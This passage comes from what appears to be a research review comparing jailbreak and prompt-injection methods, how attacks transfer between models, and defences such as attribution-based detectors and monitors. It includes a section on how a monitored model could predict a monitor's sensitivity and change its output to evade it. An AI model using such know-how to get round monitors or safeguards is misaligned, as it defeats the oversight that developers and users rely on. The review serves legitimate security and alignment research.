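An overcautious model might refuse the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" A ranking would identify "kill" as the problem, and any competent language model could then use its general knowledge of English to suggest "stop". GCG has no such source of replacements, so it has to use its gradient to estimate the value of every token in the vocabulary, which is much harder than predicting the importance of each position.

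The number of tries matters too. Suppose only one of a prompt's ten phrases matters, and a rewrite of that phrase works 30% of the time. An attacker who picks a phrase at random for each try succeeds within ten tries 26% of the time. If a ranking points to the right phrase on 80% of tries, the figure rises to 94%. Chen and colleagues measured success after 10 to 25 queries, far fewer than the hundreds of exact tests per step that probably helped random proposals match gradients.

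Knowing which words matter is less useful for writing a new prompt. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) tested this with prompts that sometimes lead a model to produce toxic text. Ordinary prompts from the dataset led to toxic text 0.6% of the time. The rate was 2.3% for new prompts made from random words of the worst prompts, and 3.0% for new prompts made from the words that explanations had singled out. Most of the increase came from knowing which prompts were bad, and the explanations added little.

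Better predictions of how well a replacement word will work might still help, because people can be poor judges of this. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words from six categories that they expected to make a model less likely to refuse, but none of the categories lowered refusals. They then measured the effect of adding each of 71,583 words to 48 prompts. In one version of this scan, the ten words with the most favourable scores lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 18.6 percentage points compared with neutral words.

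The scan took millions of runs, but a simple formula could predict much of the result from a word's embedding alone, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Someone with a model's weights could therefore estimate these effects with little computation. Someone without them would have to use another model's scores. For five of the seven models tested, the model's own scores predicted its refusals better than scores from another model did, though the researchers had deliberately included some words on which the two sets of scores disagreed.

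## Comparisons of whole attacks and tests of transfer

An attacker has to choose a complete method, with its own way of searching, scoring attempts and producing new text. Comparing whole methods on the same tasks shows which one gets results for the least time or money, but not which part of the method made the difference. A method that uses sensitivity predictions may do worse than another even if the predictions help it.

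These comparisons help show whether predictions of input sensitivity matter in practice. If a method that uses no information about a model's internals already needs fewer resources than one that uses gradients, most attackers have little reason to want better gradients.

### Language-model search against GCG

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search in which a language model writes the attacks. They tested both in AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel booking service and a team chat. In each setting they combined five user tasks with four attacker goals, for a total of 80 test cases. They ran each search four times per case and tried each resulting text six times, since an agent may act differently from one run to the next.

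In TAP, an attack model writes several injections, and the target agent reads each one. A judge model scores how far the agent followed each injection. The search drops those with low scores, and the attack model revises the rest after reading what the agent wrote and did. TAP doesn't need the target's weights, gradients or token probabilities, but an attacker planting an email would usually have to test the injections on their own copy of the agent first.

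The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action. A universal attack is a single text meant to work across many tasks. GPT-5's weights are private, so its GCG figures come from texts optimised on open models.

| Target | Kind of attack | GCG | TAP, GPT-5-mini writing | TAP, GPT-5 writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One text per task | 23.0% | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Universal | 24.1% | 10.7% | 45.2% |
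| GPT-5 | One text per task | under 1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Universal | under 1% | 0.4% | 4.7% |

With GPT-5 as the attack model, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B. A search for a single task took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG, and a universal search took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG. TAP also requires paid calls to the attack model and the judge, which these times leave out.

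The result depended heavily on the attack model. Universal TAP did worse than GCG on Qwen3-4B when GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, so a smaller budget for the attack model could have reversed the conclusion. Switching to GPT-5 made much less difference for attacks on a single task, presumably because text that must work in many situations is harder to write. Attack models also sometimes refused to help, and some wrote injections that warned the agent not to trust them.

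Average success rates on GPT-5 were low, but universal TAP succeeded at least once in four runs on 30.0% of the test cases, compared with about 14% for TAP with one text per task. These figures may matter more than the average to an attacker who can try several times or send the same text to many people.

GCG could change only the tokens around the attacker's instruction, whereas TAP could present the request as part of an ordinary document. Hofer and colleagues also found that GCG did about as well with random proposals as with gradients. The gap between GCG and TAP is therefore probably due more to what each method can write than to the guidance it gets.

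Better predictions might help TAP in a different way, by making its judge more accurate. On Qwen3-4B, the judge never missed a real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it predicted were real. False alarms can misdirect the search or end it too early, so reducing them could save effort. That would require predicting the effect of a whole text, which is a different task from ranking the words of a prompt.

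### Rankings that depend on the target

GCG has often beaten TAP in jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* gives success rates, mostly from earlier studies, for attacks on five open models. GCG had a higher rate than TAP on all five, including 43.9% to TAP's 7.3% on Llama-2 and 90.2% to 65.0% on Vicuna. The TAP runs probably used weaker attack models than GPT-5, which may explain part of the reversal.

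The same paper tests its gradient-free search, RAILS, without its other improvements. With the same number of exact tests and the same length of attack text, this basic version succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2 and GCG succeeded on 45%, a gap well within the margin of error. This result extends the earlier finding, that gradients add little to GCG, to jailbreaks.

The full version of RAILS reached 80%. Most of the improvement came from saving many candidates during the search and checking afterwards which produced harmful replies. This check would still have been needed with a perfect predictor of L, because a model can begin with the opening that L rewards and then refuse.

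Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) measured costs as well as success in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with 18 harmful requests and had the same model judge all the replies. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that is also designed to increase the model's attention to the attack text. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite human-written jailbreak templates, and PAPILLON works similarly but starts with no templates.

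| Attack | Requests that succeeded | Total time | Queries to the target | Cost of the rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | not reported | none |
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | $2.70 |

For each successful request, GPTFuzzer used 600 queries and cost about three cents, while PAPILLON used 1,650 queries and cost 68 cents. AttnGCG used the most information about the model's internals and did worst. Martignago and colleagues attribute GPTFuzzer's success largely to its pool of human-written templates, which already contained effective strategies. The exact percentages mean little with only 18 requests, but the gap between 15 successes and 1 is too large to be due to chance.

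### People, search and reinforcement learning

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers found attacks in four ways: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and a contest in which people competed for prizes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes attacks, and training adjusts its weights to make attacks that score well more likely.

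Nasr and colleagues chose for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work, so their results are not a fair comparison of the four attacks. They tested a gradient attack, GCG, on only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. This single comparison only weakly supports Hofer and colleagues, who cite the study as finding gradient methods the least effective. Nasr and colleagues do call current gradient attacks unreliable, and they recommend methods that work directly with text.

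One study compared search with people on a selected set of test cases. The search succeeded on 69% of them and the people on 100%, but the second figure counts a case as broken if any of the more than 500 participants succeeded. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a given case, the group would break it more than 99% of the time. The 100% figure is therefore much better evidence of what a large crowd can do than of what a typical person can do.

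*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or one in 31. The success rate ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 12 and 200 attempts per success. The competitors could read the whole conversation their text would be inserted into, so a real attacker would probably need more attempts.

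Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. One of the 12 defences runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search used by Nasr and colleagues got past this defence 76% of the time when the attack model had no description of it, and 95% of the time when the model had a full description. The description covered the system's design but not the influence of particular words.

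*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with other methods on Qwen3-4B, following the procedure in an earlier version of Hofer and colleagues' study. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 42.5% of cases, an evolutionary search on 40.0%, TAP on 36.6% and GCG on 23.0%. If the comparison used the same 80 cases, the top two methods differ by two cases. The TAP figure matches the one for GPT-5-mini in the table above, and TAP would have come first with GPT-5 writing the attacks.

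An attack on an agent either succeeds or fails, so nearly every attempt early in training scores zero. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-4o-mini, predict whether each new text was more likely to succeed than the best one so far. Removing these predictions lowered the success rate on simulated banking tasks from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano, which was easier to attack.

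This fits the cost model, in which guidance helps most when successes are rare. It is also some of the clearest evidence that an outside model's predictions can help attack a closed model. However, GPT-4o-mini compared whole texts and did not have to identify which words mattered.

### How well attacks transfer

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer by taking attack texts that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B and trying them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 test cases and kept only searches that had produced some successes on Qwen3-4B, so the rates in the first row are higher than before.

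| Model | One text per task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept much of their effect on Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model. Switching to another developer's model reduced success far more than switching to a larger Qwen model. An attacker who uses an open model as a surrogate therefore needs one closely related to the target, and there may be no open model closely related to GPT-5 or Claude.

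Two other studies report much better transfer. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the score that GCG lowers so that it no longer requires an exact reply. With Llama-3-8B as the source model, average success over seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. RAILS searches on several open models at once, which is difficult with gradients because models divide text into tokens differently. The table compares both methods with versions of GCG.

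| Study | Target | GCG | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
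| RAILS | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5% | 82.9% |
| RAILS | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| RAILS | GPT-4 Turbo | 19.5% | 22.0% |

### Why the transfer results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of targets. The 50.3% average combines three easily attacked models, at 72 to 88%, with four harder ones, which average 26%. Both studies tested the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and neither got above 22% with the methods in the table. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about two years later, so a further fall to under 2% would not be surprising.

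The attacks also had different goals. Those in the RAILS study and in the work of Yang and colleagues aimed to produce harmful text, which can take many forms. An attack on an agent has to make it take one particular action with the right details, such as sending a certain message to a certain address. Hofer and colleagues mention that GPT-5 often asked a question instead of acting, which was a further obstacle.

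The number of tries also affects the comparison. RAILS could send up to 20 prompts for each request, and a single harmful reply counted as success. If the prompts succeeded independently, a rate of only 1.2% per prompt would produce the 22.0% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo. The true rate per prompt is probably higher, since prompts for the same request tend to succeed or fail together, but the result may still be closer to Hofer and colleagues' figures than it looks. Repeated tries didn't raise Yang and colleagues' figures, because they used a single attack text for all 200 of their requests.

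A program checked the agents' actions in Hofer and colleagues' study, while a classifier judged the replies in the other two studies. The choice of judge can change the results greatly. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five leading models judge the same 6,840 apparent jailbreaks. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of the replies harmful, and GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful.

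Hofer and colleagues optimised on one model and acknowledge that using several might improve transfer. In the RAILS study, adding more source models raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. These percentages suggest a test set of 41 requests, so the number of successes would have risen from five to nine. This is consistent with additional models improving transfer, but the increase is too small to be strong evidence.

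Attacks trained on one developer's model sometimes work on another's, even when the goal is an exact action. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr trained attacks on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models in AgentDojo. With a single attacker's goal and 16 banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With eight combinations of task and goal from all four settings, they succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10.0% on GPT-5-nano. Eight combinations is a very small sample, and the agent usually failed to finish the user's task, which a user might notice. Still, the two Gemini results show how much a transfer rate can depend on the choice of tasks.

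The success rate below 2% across families therefore applies only to GCG attacks transferred from one small source model to a few strong targets. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 competition attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They selected these attacks for their failure to transfer, so the number can't be used to estimate a transfer rate. In the same competition, some broad strategies worked across several model families.

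### Shared ancestry and overfitting

A surrogate's family may matter because much of a model's vulnerability arises during pretraining, the first stage of training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 small models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Some shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety training examples. Others were pretrained separately on the same data, from different random starting points.

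The prompts' success rates on two models had a correlation of 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run and 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data. The correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. Of 91 attack templates, the best one on one model was also the best on the other model 67% of the time when the two shared a run and 27% of the time when they did not.

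An attacker who knows which open model a product is built on could therefore learn a lot from that model, although real products usually differ from it by more than the order of the training examples. An attacker who only imitates the target's training would get a worse surrogate. Even so, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from a separate run. All 150 models had received the same safety training, so this result is weak evidence about transfer to a much better defended model.

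*GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) found that attack text partly transferred between two small models from different developers. Text developed on a Llama model raised that model's jailbreak rate from 6.0% to 17.8%. Text developed on a Qwen model raised the Llama model's rate from 6.0% to 13.8%, an increase about two-thirds as large.

Searching harder on the surrogate can make transfer worse. The RAILS study found that longer attack texts worked better on the source model but shorter ones worked better on closed models. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG texts that had not reached a low L succeeded 71.3% of the time when reused on other requests, compared with 46.3% for those that had. The second result concerns transfer between requests, not models, but overfitting could explain both, because a text fitted too closely to one model or request exploits details that others lack.

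More accurate predictions of a surrogate's sensitivity could therefore hurt an attacker targeting a different model, by steering the search towards quirks of the surrogate. Predicting what several models have in common would avoid this problem. The refusal scores in the earlier jailbreak study may have predicted such common features, since changing the surrogate made hardly any difference.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

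AI agents can now improve attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them write better ones under a fixed compute limit. The agents developed some of the new algorithms on three small open models, using random strings of tokens as target outputs. The researchers then used these algorithms to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, print a fixed word. The best ones succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier method.

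The algorithm, rather than the attack text, transferred here. It still had to run on the target with full access to its weights, so it cannot be used directly against a closed model. The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only GCG, so published research on attacks evidently helped them.

The best new algorithms and the strongest existing one all used gradients, although the library also included gradient-free searches. This complicates the earlier evidence that gradients help little. GCG may use them badly, as the experiments with corrected rankings also suggested. *Claudini* also found that tuning alone more than halved the L reached by the strongest existing method, so comparing a carefully tuned attack with an untuned one can be misleading.

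*RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an attacking agent that builds up written guidance from its own attempts. Against the open model MiniMax-M2.5, this guidance raised the agent's success rate on one benchmark from 77.5% to 93.2% and reduced the number of attack tools it used per case from 3.0 to 1.8. Guidance written by people barely helped. The agent saved effort by learning which general approaches work, without measuring the target's sensitivity to particular words.

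Franco tested simpler automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and counting a success only if at least four of the five judges agreed. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on the two models tested with them. Franco used a newer attack model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so the higher figure may not mean that Fable 5.1 is weaker.

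The attack model was an open model run on local hardware, and it had access only to the target's replies. Most successes came within one or two rounds of revision. Better predictions could save few queries on those requests, so they would mainly help such an attacker with the more than 90% of requests on which the search failed.

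## Studies of detectors and monitors

Defenders can also measure which parts of an input control an output. If a passage in an email is the reason an agent is about to send money, a program can remove the passage or stop the payment. The defender needs to know only position importance, whereas an attacker also needs new text that works.

### Tracing an agent's action to its cause

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe a defence for agents that read untrusted material such as web pages. It does nothing until the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message. A program then scores the user's request and each untrusted passage by how much they support the action:

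Δ(X) = log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except X)

The program flags any passage that scores higher than the user's request. An adjustable margin makes the test stricter or looser.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order soup, but the restaurant's web page contains a planted instruction to order cake. The agent proposes cake, which has a probability of 0.8. The probability of cake is 0.6 without the user's request and 0.001 without the page. The request scores 0.3 and the page scores 6.7, so the program flags the page. A language model then removes the instructions from the page, the program blanks out the agent's reasoning from after it read the page, and the agent chooses again.

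Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this requires, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B. The defender then uses a surrogate model, as an attacker might.

The defence was tested in a simulated shop, where the attacker could read the conversation and plant instructions in the product catalogue. It reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Without attacks, it lowered the agent's task completion from 73.6% to 71.0% and made the agent take 38% longer. A classifier trained to recognise injections reduced attack success to 5.6%, but task completion fell to 55.1%.

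An action can also legitimately depend on outside text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice and has it look up the account number. The user authorised the payment, but it still depends on the tool that supplies the number.

Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the CausalArmor score from its published description and tested it on 24 constructed cases. In each case, they changed only whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied a necessary detail. With both scoring models they tried, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases when the tool supplied the detail. On average, this harmless change moved the score about twice as far as switching to an unauthorised action did.

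The table shows how often the score flagged each kind of action at two thresholds. The standard threshold flags a passage if it scores higher than the request. The second is the threshold that caught the most unauthorised actions without flagging any authorised ones.

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Standard | 62.5% | 75.0% |
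| Llama-3.3-70B | No false alarms | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | No false alarms | 0% | 37.5% |

The researchers found the no-false-alarm thresholds by searching the same data, so the thresholds would probably do worse on new cases. But they designed the cases to expose this problem, and false alarms are probably rarer in ordinary use. After a false alarm, CausalArmor also edits the passage and allows a second try, so the agent may still finish the task.

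*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to separate information from instructions. The program rewrites outside text to keep the facts but make it less commanding. For example, "Order the cake" might become "The text says that the cake should be ordered". The program then reruns the agent's latest step with the rewritten text. If the agent no longer proposes the same kind of action, the program blocks the original action. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the original action still fits the user's request.

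None of four standard attacks succeeded against this defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Without attacks, the defence raised task completion from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. Runs took almost three times as long with it. The tests excluded cases in which the user had left the choice of actions to the outside text, such as a request to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker could edit.

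In their matched cases, Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The defence looked better when they let agents continue after a block. In 14 tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome fell from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. After 12 of 13 blocked unauthorised actions, the agent went on to do what the user had asked. But all nine runs in which AttriGuard blocked an authorised action failed to produce the result the user wanted.

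A simpler defence would be to ask the agent why it chose an action. He et al. consider this unsafe, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may invent a justification for doing so. Self-explainers might have the same weakness, since a copy of the model would also have to read the planted text.

### Masking parts of an image

Attackers can also manipulate a model by changing an image in ways too small for people to notice. A vision model converts an image into tokens, each a list of numbers. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) blanked out short stretches of these tokens in successful attacks. Blanking out most stretches made no difference, but the attack usually failed without certain small groups of tokens.

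Their defence scores every image token with one forward and one backward pass, blanks out the top 5%, and lets the model answer as usual. It treats every image this way, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate. On three small open models, it lowered the success rate of one family of attacks from between 90.5 and 99.6% to between 0 and 1.6%. The average answer time rose from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

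Zhang and colleagues report in their appendix that the model's score on a general test fell from 62.3 to 56.8, although they say that the model loses virtually none of its ability. Its accuracy at recognising tiny objects in large images fell from 67.6% to 61.8%.

The defender has to choose which part of the output to trace. Tracing the probability of the reply's first token takes the least computation, but it can fail if the attacker's reply starts with the same token as the normal one. Zhang and colleagues call this *token alignment*. Suppose a model would normally describe a photo as "This is a teapot", but describes an altered version as "This is a submarine". Tracing the word "This" does not reveal which parts of the image produced "submarine".

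The gradient also becomes very small when the model is nearly certain of the first token. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − p, where p is its probability. The slope falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. The same saturation made "good" look unimportant in the soup review.

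Zhang and colleagues instead trace the hidden state from which the model computes the first token. Their score for image token j is

s_j = ‖∇_j ‖h‖‖

Here h is the hidden state, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and ∇_j is the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent token j. The hidden state may contain information about later words even when the first word is the same. The researchers prove that this score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the whole reply would. However, the proof relies on the strong assumption that h must change in nearly its own direction to produce the later words.

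In practice, the new score is only a partial fix. When the first tokens differed, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with either score. When they matched, attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time with the first-token score and 24.6% with the new one. The reduction was proportionally larger for two published jailbreaks that control how the reply begins, whose success rates fell from 13.1% to 7.9% and from 31.5% to 20.2%.

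### Confidence in the first token

The first token of a reply can still help detect jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that models are often less certain how to begin a reply to a jailbreak than to an ordinary prompt. The paper's detector adds a short sentence to the start of the prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a good assistant. It then flags the prompt if the probability of the most likely first token is below a threshold. This measures the model's confidence in its output but doesn't show which input words led to it.

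The detector also divides the raw scores by a temperature, which can change which prompt looks more suspicious. In an example from the paper, three possible tokens have raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 after one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 after another. Without this step, the top probabilities are 73% and 79%, and the first prompt looks more suspicious. At a temperature of 2 they are 62% and 58%, and the second does.

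Chen and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a random jailbreak looks more suspicious than a random ordinary prompt. Guessing would score 0.5. Across six open models and four groups of attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. The added sentence made a large difference on some models. For one automated attack on Vicuna-7B, it raised the AUC from 0.17, which means the model was usually more confident on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts, to 0.80.

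The detector adds very little processing time. A set of ordinary prompts took 396 seconds to process with it and 394 without. But a detector with a high AUC can raise many false alarms. If the scores for jailbreaks and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.96 would catch about 56% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUC of 0.80 would catch only 13%. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, even the better detector would raise about 18 false alarms at that rate for every jailbreak it caught.

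### Attention to jailbreak suffixes

GCG attacks have a more specific internal signature. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to generate 1,200 suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) for the small open model Gemma2-2B. A chat model's input ends with a few standard tokens that mark where the reply begins. When they blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all the attacks that had previously succeeded failed.

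They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to what the last of these tokens received through attention. The measure accounts for each token's content as well as its attention weight, because a token can get a lot of attention but contribute little. Successful GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. The harmful request itself contributed very little in the later layers. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to contribute more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the most informative layers.

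As a defence, Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the final tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. The success rate of attacks that had worked 60% of the time fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The signature might be suitable for a detector, though they did not build one. Measuring it takes a single forward pass, and the more broadly effective suffixes contributed more even when the model refused. A detector might therefore catch an attacker's early failed attempts. It would probably miss many other jailbreaks, since hand-written ones had a much weaker signature. It might also miss attack text placed before the request, which drew less attention than the request in Eddoubi and colleagues' tests.

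Attackers can also use this finding. When Ben-Tov and colleagues modified GCG to favour suffixes with this signature, the suffixes worked on 1.1 to 4.5 times as many requests on average, with no extra computation. This is direct evidence that knowing how a prompt influences a model can strengthen an attack, although the modified search requires access to the model's weights.

### Cheaper adversarial training

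Developers can also use sensitivity to make models more robust. In adversarial training, they repeatedly attack a model and train it to give the right answer anyway. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this for language models used as classifiers. It starts from a version of adversarial training that alters the model's internal values instead of searching for words. Even in this version, generating the attacks takes about two-thirds of the computation.

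To reduce this cost, they generate the attacks on a smaller copy of the model with some of its neurons removed. They score each neuron on a set of training examples by adding up

|a × ∂ℓ/∂a|

where a is the neuron's activation and ℓ is the classifier's error. Each term estimates how much the error would change if the neuron were switched off. Gradient attribution uses the same calculation to score input words.

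Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons in one type of layer cut the computation per training step by about 20%. Adding a less computationally intensive way of updating the model brought the average saving to 29.6%, with a loss of robustness that the paper calls moderate. The same amount of computation would then allow about 1.4 times as many training steps, which might or might not make up for the lost robustness.

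### Whether predictions help anyone evade a monitor

Monitors are a common safeguard for agents that work with little supervision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers typically have one leading model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. The post defines a system's *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch it.

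The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The earlier *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how oversight might erode, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

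An outsider trying to get past a classifier can submit text and see what it blocks, but each attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. Predicting which words matter could reduce the number of attempts, as it sometimes did in the attacks on text classifiers.

A monitored model is in a different position because it writes the text that the monitor reads. If it could predict what would raise the monitor's score, it could change its output before the monitor read it. It would then need no test queries and would leave no failed attempts to find.

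None of the studies cited here gave a person or a model predictions of a monitor's sensitivity and measured whether evasion became easier. Research on self-explainers offers only indirect evidence, because those models learned to predict their own outputs and a monitor has a different task. In one test by Li and colleagues, a closely related model explained the target model as well as the target explained itself. A model might therefore predict a monitor from its own family more accurately, which would be a reason to choose a monitor from a different family. However, Kim and colleagues found that scoring models gave a better balance of speed and security when they were related to the agent's model.

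Researchers could study this ability without training a model to evade anything. For example, they could show a model two harmless summaries and ask which one a monitor would score as more suspicious.

### How attackers and defenders compare

A model's developer has the weights, sees the whole input and can measure sensitivity directly instead of predicting it. Someone who plants text in an email usually has none of these advantages. Companies that build products on closed models see the inputs but lack the weights, so they have to use a surrogate, as in CausalArmor, or run the agent again, as in AttriGuard.

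But the defender has to choose a defence first, and attackers can then adapt to it. The table compares the success of standard attacks with that of attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | Standard attacks | Attacks designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Image masking, smaller changes to the image | 0.9% | 19.1% |
| Image masking, larger changes to the image | 0% | 31.8% |
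| AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
| AttriGuard on Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.8% |

Both defences still helped. Without masking, the image attacks succeeded 82.7% of the time with smaller changes and 68.2% with larger ones. The AttriGuard figures are only four and six successes in 61 cases, with up to 200 tries per case. Raising the limit to 500 tries produced no more successes on Gemini. The attackers in these tests could also see which actions AttriGuard blocked, but a real outsider usually couldn't.

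How much attackers can adapt depends heavily on what they have access to. The first-token detector's AUC fell to 0.48, no better than guessing, when attackers knew about the detector and had Vicuna's weights. The AUC was about 0.9 when they developed the same kind of attack on a different model. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the detector from attackers. Kim and colleagues advise keeping the scoring model secret or changing it regularly, because attackers could otherwise practise on their own copy.

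Speed also matters more to a defender than to an attacker, because a defender has to check many harmless inputs to find a few bad ones, while an attacker uses compute only for attacks. A fast sensitivity predictor could therefore be worth training for defence. However, the defences described here all take their measurements directly, and attackers might look for inputs on which a predictor is wrong.

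## What deployed systems reveal and what real attackers use

Keeping a detector secret does little good if the provider's interface shows outsiders how the system reacts to each change in their input. Besides the reply, commercial services may return token probabilities, training losses, summaries of the model's reasoning, reasons for refusing and citations, all of which carry some information about input sensitivity. Providers have been restricting several of these outputs, often to stop competitors from copying their models.

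### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are the most direct of these outputs. Suppose a model answers "No" to a harmless question with probability 99.9%, and deleting one phrase lowers this to 97%. A user who sees the probabilities can measure the change with two calls, while a user who sees only text would need about 100 calls without the phrase to have a good chance of seeing even one different answer.

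OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists an option that returns probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the model is very unlikely to give the reply an attacker wants, that reply does not appear in the list, so the attacker cannot see early progress towards it. According to the page, support for the interface's options varies between models, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply.

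Support for token probabilities has been inconsistent. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models don't support them. But several GPT-5 models returned the probability of the chosen token when users switched reasoning off. Some of these models gave a server error when users also requested the probabilities of alternative tokens. The error later went away on one model, so it looks more like a bug than a policy. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in July 2025.

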